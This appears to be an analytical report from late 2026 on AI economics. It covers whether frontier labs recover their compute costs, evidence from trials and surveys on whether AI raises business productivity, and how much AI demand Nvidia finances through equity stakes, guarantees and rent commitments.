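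Annualized figures aren't always misleading, however. Anthropic's was $47 billion in late May, and four times its actual second-quarter revenue is $46 billion.

### Do the models earn back their cost?

Neither lab publishes accounts for individual models, so outsiders can only roughly estimate whether a model has earned back its costs. Growth rates in the amended filing imply that Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, for research and customers combined. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue exceeded all its compute costs by $6 billion. Some of the models it was selling by then were newer, and the $6 billion also had to cover staff pay. Still, the models Anthropic developed in 2025 have very probably earned back the cost of the compute used to develop them.

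The next models have to earn much more, because Anthropic spent more than twice as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in those nine months of 2025. They may also have less time to do it. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth that quarter partly to a "rough patch" in the practical quality of Anthropic's models, when several versions of Opus were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

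OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, helped by the popular GPT-6, released in September. Two months later it was selling GPT-6.2, which early testers disliked. GPT-6.2 may still earn back its cost, and some of what OpenAI learned from training it will go into later models. But with customers switching this easily, a lab can't count on selling any model for a full year. There is no good evidence on whether OpenAI's models earn back their cost.

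### What could narrow the margins

Price cuts hurt profit much more than they hurt revenue. Suppose a lab spends 40 cents to produce a million tokens and sells them for $1.

| New price | Profit per million tokens | Sales needed to keep revenue | Sales needed to keep gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $0.40 | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | 2 times | 6 times |
| $0.20 | –$0.20 | 5 times | impossible |

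OpenAI cut prices by similar amounts in July, 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. An 80% cut makes sense only if the tokens cost very little to produce, or if the lab is willing to lose money to win customers.

Lower prices appear to have hurt Anthropic only modestly so far. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is under 4% of revenue, but slightly more than the operating loss.

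Any company with enough chips can sell tokens from open models without having paid for the training, so competition pushes the price of those tokens toward the cost of the compute. A frontier lab has to charge more than that to recover its research spending, which it can do only while its models are clearly better than the open ones.

Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, at the start of December, and Forlini reports a good reception in its first few days. An open model can take business from the best models without matching them. Suppose a customer has 100 coding tasks that would cost $1 each on a frontier lab's model, and an open model costs a tenth as much and completes 60 of them. The customer could try all 100 on the open model for $10, then send the 40 failures to the lab for $40. The customer's bill drops from $100 to $50, and the lab's revenue drops from $100 to $40. This works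 only where the customer can tell cheaply that an answer is wrong. Software with good automatic tests meets that condition, and coding is one of the labs' best markets.

Huang told Arcuri that the world needs both kinds of model and that use of both is soaring. He may well be right, but he was speaking for Nvidia. By his account, nearly all open models run on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gets paid whichever model the customer picks, while a lab gets paid only if the customer picks one of its own.

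Labs can also lose money on flat subscriptions. At Terra's July prices, $20 buys about 7 million tokens. A $20-a-month subscriber whose agents use half a million tokens per session reaches that amount after 14 sessions. Further sessions that month are effectively free, and before long the lab loses money on that customer. Light users make up for this, and labs can limit usage, though this may annoy their keenest customers. OpenAI, with more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, is probably more exposed than Anthropic, which earns most of its money from metered use.

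### What could widen them

Agents have the opposite effect on customers who pay by the token. If agents need as much extra compute as Huang said, a business that switches from chat to agents will spend far more, and the lab gains that revenue without finding a new customer. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests something like this has been happening.

Cheaper production would also help. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace the expensive short-term compute, and Vera Rubin should cut the cost of a token by a factor of about ten. In the example above, if a million tokens cost 4 cents to produce instead of 40, they would earn a margin of 46 cents even at half the original price. The labs would keep that gain only until their competitors had the same machines.

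Huang treats scarcity as the one thing holding the labs back, but it also protects their prices, because customers who can't get enough good tokens elsewhere won't haggle much. Scarcity also raises the labs' costs, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. OpenAI may already have less of this price protection than Huang described, since it reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool. A company that could sell every token at a good price would have had little reason to do that.

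When the shortage ends, token prices and chip rents should both fall. A lab that rents by the month would benefit from the lower rents almost immediately. Anthropic, which is replacing its short-term compute with multiyear contracts, would sell tokens at the lower prices while still paying the old rents for much of its capacity.

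## Is AI doing useful work for the businesses that pay for it?

A lab can sell tokens at a profit even if the buyer gains nothing, and businesses buy plenty of software that never pays off. Repeat purchases are better evidence that a product is useful than a single sale. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, mostly under terms that let them stop at any time, and few would do that with a useless product. But a company can take years to notice that a tool isn't worth its price, especially if it can't measure the work well.

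AI is worth buying if it raises the value of the buyer's output, or lowers its other costs, by more than the bill. Suppose a firm spends $200 a month on AI for an engineer who costs it $100 an hour. Saving two hours a month covers the bill only if the engineer spends them on work worth at least $100 an hour. If those hours go into correcting the model's mistakes, or into a feature no customer wants, the firm loses $200.

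Huang's examples of useful work on the August call ranged from trading floors to drug labs and cybersecurity startups, according to PYMNTS. Such examples are easy to find, but few include what the business paid for the AI.

### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot. In 2026 it moved the software that runs Copilot's agents from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The lead engineer, Stephen Toub, and his team finished more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. Toub estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

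The tokens cost 15 cents per line. For a rough comparison, suppose the old way would have taken five engineers, each costing $250,000 a year. It would then have cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million, or 10 to 20 times the AI bill. As Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, the project's cost also includes the time of Toub's teammates, who built some of the parts and reviewed the work. Even if their time cost four times as much as the tokens, the total would have been about half of the lower estimate.

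GitHub saved that money only if it would otherwise have paid for the rewrite the old way, and it probably wouldn't have. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says in its summary that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If GitHub wouldn't have paid $1.25 million for the job, it presumably valued the job at less than that. Its gain is therefore the value of the new software minus the bill. In GitHub's own tests, the new software ran 3 to 6 times faster as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program, an option that users still have to switch on. The extra speed may please customers or reduce server costs, but the tests don't measure its dollar value.

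Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because an agent can use the old program as a specification and check the new one against it. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, which gave it many chances to catch mistakes. Designing a new product is harder because there is no existing program to check it against. Engineer's Codex adds that rewrites have traditionally made engineers feel productive while doing little for the business.

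The example is also subject to selection bias, because a company whose rewrite had gone badly would have been less eager to write about it. GitHub sells the tool it used, and it advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, so fixing bugs may add to the cost later.

### Testing AI on experienced developers

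A randomized trial avoids the selection problem because chance decides which tasks get AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

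The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown applies to people who already knew their code very well and used models that are now more than a year and a half old. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is the more lasting result, since much of the other evidence on AI at work consists of people's own estimates.

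METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ranges in brackets in the table are confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each result.

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| 10 who came back | From August 2025 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
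| 47 newcomers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

Both later ranges include the possibility of no effect. METR (2026) called the new data unreliable when it published them in February, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50 and struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

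The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could evidently tell, at least partly, where AI would help, so holding those tasks back made AI look less useful than it was. METR thinks the true speedup is likely higher than its estimate but doesn't know how much higher.

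METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (gives it extra training for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The gain is large, but it comes from a small pilot with one clearly scored task, and the study doesn't compare working with AI to working without it.

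Trials in other jobs have tended to find moderate gains. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced gained the most, while the best gained a little speed and lost a little quality. For an employer, issues resolved per hour is a much better measure than lines of code, because someone has to handle each issue anyway.

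Anthropic is an extreme case of heavy AI use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An insurer or a hospital shouldn't expect the same result, since it pays full price for its tokens and doesn't employ the people who built the model.

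### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys show much larger gains from AI than trials do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks 3 times as fast. When asked about value instead of speed, they gave median estimates that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

The two answers differ partly because people take on different work when some tasks become quicker. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The measured speedup is huge because the dashboard would have taken far longer by hand, but the researcher would never have spent that time on something so unimportant. GitHub's rewrite may be a larger example of the same thing. A buyer who multiplies hours "saved" by an hourly wage will value both projects as if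 people would otherwise have done them by hand.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

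Measuring the work instead of asking people about it doesn't entirely solve this problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. The time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only the tasks people gave to the agent, and they count a task in full even if nobody would otherwise have done it.

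*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, is the fullest survey outside software. It covers 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. On average, they said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. That is about 15% of a 45-hour week, a smaller gain than the software workers' threefold speedup and easier to believe. But it is still the scientists' own estimate, and most of the researchers who published it work for a company that sells AI.

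In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) writes that, alongside the extra research, nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also spent a lot of time checking what AI had produced. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still held back by tasks AI may not yet be very good at.

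Lab work can limit how much AI increases a scientist's output. Suppose a project needs four weeks of reading, analysis and writing, and six weeks in the lab. If AI halves the first part, the project takes eight weeks instead of ten, so the scientist can complete 25% more projects. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the gain would be only 67%. Meanwhile, the scientist can think up hypotheses much faster than before, so more of them wait to be tested.

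The same thing can happen in an office where agents write code quickly but two senior engineers must approve it, or where AI drafts contracts for a legal department that still reads every line. The employer pays for all the extra code and contracts but benefits only from what the reviewers approve. It can hire more reviewers or relax the checks where mistakes do little harm, but that takes time.

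### What companies report

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most American firms used it lightly or not at all. The staff did most of the analysis in June 2026.

PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in late 2025 for its *29th Global CEO Survey*, published early in 2026. Of these, 30% credited AI with higher revenue over the past year and 26% with lower costs. Since 12% reported both, about 44% reported at least one and 56% reported neither.

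For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The two surveys asked different questions and covered different periods, so their results don't conflict, but most firms in both reported no benefit. Both surveys came before most of 2026's improvement in agents.

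Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a similar account in July to 冯迪凡 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said most firms haven't really used AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. The rest have become less productive for now, because they pay people to experiment with AI and have no extra output to show for it yet. Economists call this dip before a rise a *J-curve*, after its shape on a chart.

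Counting firms in this way is somewhat misleading as a test of Huang's claim, because a survey gives a small firm that spends $300 on chatbot subscriptions the same weight as one that spends $10 million on agents. Spending is concentrated, with five customers supplying about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If the biggest buyers benefit, most of the money may be well spent even though most firms notice no benefit. A survey weighted by spending would be far more useful.

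Businesses that buy AI rarely report what it earned or saved them as a separate item in their accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although the effects aren't clear in national data. Managers know that investors like to hear this. Some also attribute layoffs to AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that this was an excuse for having hired too many people around the pandemic.

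### The 95% figure

Many people still quote a much bleaker number from *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. It said that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The number came from a narrower finding about AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Critics objected that the other 95% included organizations that had never tried one. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, which isn't terrible for new business software.

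They also criticized the small, hand-picked sample and the short time that projects had to show results. Project NANDA wasn't neutral either. It develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommended more adaptable systems of that kind. The report found that general chatbots had spread much further than specialized tools, and that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work. The companies' financial accounts would miss much of any benefit from that personal use. The report is reasonable evidence that companies struggled to get early AI projects past the pilot stage. It can't support a failure rate for 2025, and it has little bearing on the agents of late 2026.

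### Does AI show in national productivity?

If many firms were getting more done per hour, it should eventually show in *labor productivity*, the economy's output divided by the hours people work. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, as output grew and hours didn't change.

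| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Four quarters to September 2026 | 2.4% |
| July to September 2026, annualized | 4.9% |

Full-year productivity growth is a better guide than the quarterly figure, and it is only slightly above the average since 1947. The quarterly figure of 4.9% is an annual rate, which means that productivity rose by about 1.2% in three months, roughly half of the whole year's growth. A single revision raised that rate from the first estimate of 3.6%. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) describes the quarterly data as volatile and suggests that the surge could explain why companies hired so few people while the economy grew quickly.

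Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and economists disagree about why. Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the end of *labor hoarding*. During the pandemic, firms kept more workers than they needed because replacements were hard to find. When business picked up, they could produce more without hiring, which raises output per hour even with no new technology.

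According to 虎嗅网's summary of Luck's evidence, slower growth in labor accounts for the whole improvement. Across industries, past hoarding predicted productivity gains, but none of six measures of AI use or exposure reliably did. Luck also cites the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, which is meant to measure how much more the economy gets from the same workers and equipment. Adjusted for how hard firms were using both, it rose just 0.07% in the year to March 2026.

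The Fed staff similarly concluded that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Mihov went further and told Yicai in July that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. But all of them were using data from before the strong third quarter. Labor hoarding also becomes a weaker explanation each year, because firms can't keep running down the same surplus of workers.

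The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found that output per hour in the information sector has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, well ahead of the economy as a whole. An effect should appear there first, because the sector includes software companies, which use AI heavily. But it also includes companies that sell AI, and their sales count as its output. Carollo and colleagues note that makers of AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.

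Corporate profit figures also combine AI's sellers with its customers. BLS reports that American nonfinancial corporations made 18.7% more profit per unit of output than a year earlier, but that group includes Nvidia and Microsoft, so the increase doesn't establish that AI's customers are benefiting. In manufacturing, which sells few AI services, productivity fell 0.1% over the year.

Productivity gains could plausibly be delayed even if AI works well. Firms have to train staff, change who checks what and drop procedures designed for slower work, and the hours they spend on this reduce measured productivity at first. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the gains won't appear until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. This is too strong, because cutting costs raises productivity if output holds up. But a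 firm that uses AI only to do its old work with fewer people will eventually run out of costs to cut.

Furman takes a middle position. He told Yicai that AI had probably added a total of about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019, and that he expected growth of around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Half a percent of the roughly $32 trillion American economy is $160 billion a year. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion, some of it from consumers and much of it from outside the United States. If Furman's estimate is right, AI may well have been worth what American businesses were paying the labs. But the gain works out at less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth per year, which is far too small to pick out in the national figures.

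Paying for the planned data centers would take much more than this. The five largest cloud companies are expected to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, equal to about 4% of American output. Spread over five years, that is $260 billion a year before electricity, staff or interest, and the 2028 budget would add to it. Some of the income could come from abroad and from advertising, but for businesses to provide most of it and still gain more than they pay, their gains would have to be several times Furman's estimate, which is large enough that they should show up clearly in economic statistics.

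## How much of the demand does Nvidia help to finance?

If businesses don't yet gain enough from AI to pay for all the new data centers, someone else has to cover the difference. Most of that money comes from the cloud companies' older businesses, from lenders and from investors in AI labs. Some comes from Nvidia, which has bought shares in its customers, promised to pay some of their landlords if the customers default, and agreed to rent capacity the customers can't fill.

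Critics call this *circular financing*, in which a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab. The lab uses the money to rent compute from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports that $7 billion as revenue. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost $1.75 billion to make, which leaves $5.25 billion of gross profit.

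The sale is real, and Nvidia now owns part of the lab. After buying the shares and making and selling the chips, Nvidia has $4.75 billion less cash than before. If the lab does well, Nvidia has in effect bought $10 billion of shares at less than half price. If the lab fails, Nvidia loses the $4.75 billion, although it will already have reported a healthy profit. The $7 billion of revenue started out as Nvidia's own money, so it is weak evidence of what anyone else would pay for the chips.

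A guarantee can have a similar effect without Nvidia paying anything at first. A bank lends to a customer because Nvidia has promised to pay if the customer can't, and Nvidia then records the customer's chip purchase as an ordinary sale.

### Shares in the labs

On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, "a small fraction" of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. She didn't say which period. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the July quarter shows the company spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in six months, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier and equal to 57% of its operating cash flow for those months. The fraction wasn't small in that half of the year unless most of the money went to companies other than the labs.

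Even so, the investments account for only a small part of Nvidia's revenue. If the labs spend 70% of the $50 billion on compute, as Kress said AI startups do with their funding, and two-thirds of that pays for Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia gets back about $23 billion. That is roughly 5% of the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027, and the labs will probably take more than a year to spend the money.

Huang told Arya that his only regret was not investing more and sooner. The shares have done well so far, but their value depends on the same demand that drives chip sales. Parekh values Nvidia's whole portfolio, including its stakes in neoclouds and other companies, at nearly $100 billion.

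### The $500 billion of outside capital

The financing plans that Nvidia announced on 10 August with Apollo, BlackRock and four other firms are much larger, but the money would come mainly from pension funds, insurers and other outside investors. Kress said the financing would let labs build AI infrastructure "at relatively attractive rates". A borrower who owes $48 billion on a one-gigawatt site would save about $1.4 billion a year by paying 6% interest instead of 9%.

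$500 billion would pay for about 8 gigawatts at $60 billion per gigawatt. Kress expected all of Nvidia's neocloud partners together to have that much at the end of 2026. About $330 billion of the $500 billion would go to Nvidia. Nvidia described the plans as subject to definitive agreements, so it is too early to count that money as demand.

The final contracts will also determine how much risk Nvidia takes. If Nvidia only brings lenders and borrowers together, the lenders carry the risk. If it puts in $50 billion and agrees to absorb the first losses, a 10% loss on the whole $500 billion would wipe out its contribution. At the end of July, Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in infrastructure financiers.

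### The Ohio site

In August Nvidia agreed to support a data center campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing in Pike County, Ohio. An OpenAI affiliate will lease the first 4.25 gigawatts. If the affiliate defaults in certain ways, Nvidia has to pay up to $105 billion toward the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, but not the computers.

The guarantee will start small and grow as SB Energy builds the campus in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Each phase adds to the guarantee only when it meets certain conditions, including having a data center ready for service, according to Nvidia's written commentary, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research. If the phases were equal, each would add up to $11.7 billion. Nvidia's exposure to each phase should then shrink as OpenAI makes its payments over a 20-year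 lease, so the total will probably peak below $105 billion.

Nvidia's 10-Q says its Ohio guarantee covers "defined portions of lease and power payments", so by its own description, Nvidia stands behind at least some of OpenAI's rent. Press accounts describe the guarantee differently. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reported that it covers the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* calls it a residual value guaranty, normally a promise about what an asset will be worth later, and that may well be its legal form.

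In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. This matters because OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeño, as Arya pointed out on the August call. Kress said the site could go through several upgrades over 20 years. At $40 billion per gigawatt, one full set of Vera Rubin equipment would bring Nvidia $170 billion in revenue. At a 72% gross margin, that is $122 billion of gross profit, more than the guarantee could cost.

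That makes it a good deal for Nvidia, as long as someone pays for the chips, which the guarantee doesn't cover. OpenAI or its partners would have to find $170 billion for the first set of equipment, more than three times OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia is liable only while OpenAI is financially weak.

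Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. Kress also promised credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts at a second frontier lab, which she didn't name. That could mean up to $80 billion of Nvidia's equipment.

### Minimum revenue for neoclouds

Nvidia makes it easier for neoclouds without a single large tenant to borrow by promising to pay for part of their capacity if others don't. In exchange, it takes a share of their rental income above the amount it guarantees.

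The table shows how such a contract might work. In this invented example, a full data center earns $100 million a year, and Nvidia guarantees $40 million and receives 20% of anything above that.

| Outside customers pay | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | Neocloud is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | $12m | $88m |
| $60m | $0 | $4m | $56m |
| $40m | $0 | $0 | $40m |
| $10m | $30m | $0 | $40m |

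Kress said that in this model "we get paid twice", once for the equipment and again from the rent. But if a neocloud can't fill its data center, it won't buy more chips, and Nvidia will owe it money. Nvidia can, though, use the capacity it pays for to do its own research.

By the end of July, Nvidia had promised up to $36 billion under these contracts, with the first $6 billion falling in fiscal 2028. A neocloud may take the capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to someone who pays more, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. Nvidia had also signed $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. If it can't find takers, it will have to pay the rent itself for about fifteen years. (It had committed another $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for its own research, so it's also a customer of the kind of company that buys its chips.)

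The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for firms that expand its market beyond the tech giants. According to Parekh, the total consists of $164.5 billion in guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of the $108.5 billion in guarantees that Nvidia had disclosed by August, $36 billion of minimum-revenue contracts and $20 billion of leases. About 60% of the total that the headline assigns to neoclouds is therefore the Ohio guarantee, which supports OpenAI.

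The comparison with a central bank is still useful, partly because of where it fails. A central bank can create money in a crisis, but Nvidia gets its money from selling chips, so it would have the least to offer when its customers most needed financing.

Some neoclouds already needed help in October 2026. Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15% to 20% in a week, and that the yield investors demanded on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. At that rate, interest on $48 billion of debt for a one-gigawatt site would be $7.2 billion a year. With the $9.7 billion for depreciation and electricity, the site would cost nearly $17 billion a year, more than the $10 billion to $15 billion it appears to earn in rent. New loans secured on the chips would carry a lower interest rate, but the calculation shows how much a neocloud can gain from borrowing on Nvidia's credit.

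Dina (2026), in *Huang*, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia was also in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud, after Firmus tried and failed to sell shares to the public. If Nvidia goes ahead, it will be funding a customer that had just failed to raise money from public investors.

### What changed in November

Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion (9%) in a quarter to reach $118 billion by 25 October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee was still capped at $105 billion, so the increase came from the other guarantees, which nearly quadrupled from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

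EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything on the guarantees. That is weak evidence that they are safe, because most of the $118 billion can't come due until the first Ohio lease begins.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, also said the Ohio guarantee applies only once the project's financing, land, power and compute purchases are all under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then, but it isn't protected if a tenant moves in and later runs out of money, which is the larger danger with OpenAI.

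She presented this as a clarification of existing terms and told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Technopolis News also relays reports that Kress had resisted some of Huang's more ambitious deals and had cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion.

Investors had reason to welcome the lower figure. When reports of the larger guarantee appeared in July, the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to an investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The price was still low, but the rise was large for a company whose profits were doubling.

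### A quarter of next year's business

In August Kress estimated that labs Nvidia supports with its balance sheet would bring in "roughly a quarter" of Nvidia's business next year. If Nvidia's revenue grows 70% in fiscal 2028, as the company forecast then, that share would be about $180 billion.

This is the best available estimate of how much demand Nvidia helps to finance. It may be too high, because a supported lab also buys compute on its own credit. Kress said the second lab had already secured substantial capacity that way. The estimate could instead be too low, because it counts only labs. Kress said the rest of the compute would be used by customers that are investment-grade or backed by an investment-grade company. Nvidia is itself investment-grade, so these customers could include a neocloud that relies on Nvidia's guarantee.

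The share also appears to be rising. EconoTimes reported in November that Kress expected the major frontier labs to supply about 15% of data center revenue in 2026. That would be about $59 billion. If she meant roughly the same labs in August, their purchases would triple in a year and account for about 40% of Nvidia's growth.

On Nvidia's own figures, however, it could do without most of that money for now. Customers' forecasts in August implied that sales would double to about $850 billion in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected to be able to supply only about $720 billion. If the supported labs dropped out and demand fell by $180 billion, Nvidia's sales could still grow by almost 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, but they would have to be exaggerating a lot for sales to fall.

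Nvidia has reasons to guarantee rent even though it already has more orders than it can fill. One is to keep the labs from moving to other companies' chips or their own. Another is that the Ohio site won't open until 2028 at the earliest, when the shortage may have ended. The support probably matters more for sales at the end of the decade than for the ones Huang was describing in August.

### Lucent and Nortel

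Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, and its Canadian rival Nortel also helped customers buy their equipment during the internet boom. Many customers were new phone and internet companies building networks well ahead of their revenue. The table compares the loans and guarantees that the two companies had promised around the end of 2000 with Nvidia's commitments in August 2026, excluding Nvidia's shareholdings.

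| Supplier | Support promised to customers | Share of the supplier's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | $8.1bn | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | about $3bn | about 10% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $164.5bn | 39% |
| Nvidia without the Ohio site | $59.5bn | 14% |

Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless phone and internet connections to offices. In the spring of 2001 it refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. Dozens of similar companies failed in those years. They stopped repaying their loans and ordering equipment at the same time, and the equipment they left behind competed with the manufacturers' new equipment.

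Over the next two fiscal years Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans, but the fall in sales hurt it far more. Excluding the businesses it had spun off, its yearly revenue dropped from about $29 billion to $12 billion. Nortel's fell by about two-thirds.

Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent was. It earned $183 billion in the nine months to October 2026, more than all the support it had promised customers by August. Lucent's promises equaled nearly seven years of its profit. Most of Nvidia's support is also contingent, while customers had already drawn on some of Lucent's loans. The nearest thing Nvidia offers to a loan is extra time to pay, between 90 days and a year, and only for investment-grade customers.

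But Lucent's experience supports the strongest criticism of Nvidia's deals, which is that losses on them would come at the same time as a fall in chip sales. Some of the labs and neoclouds that buy from Nvidia rely on its credit, so their decisions that AI pays are less independent than they look to outsiders. If demand for AI fell short, the labs' shares would lose value, neoclouds would call on their minimum revenue, a tenant in Ohio might default, and orders for new chips would drop, all within a year or two. Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts it had ordered on the assumption that sales would keep growing.

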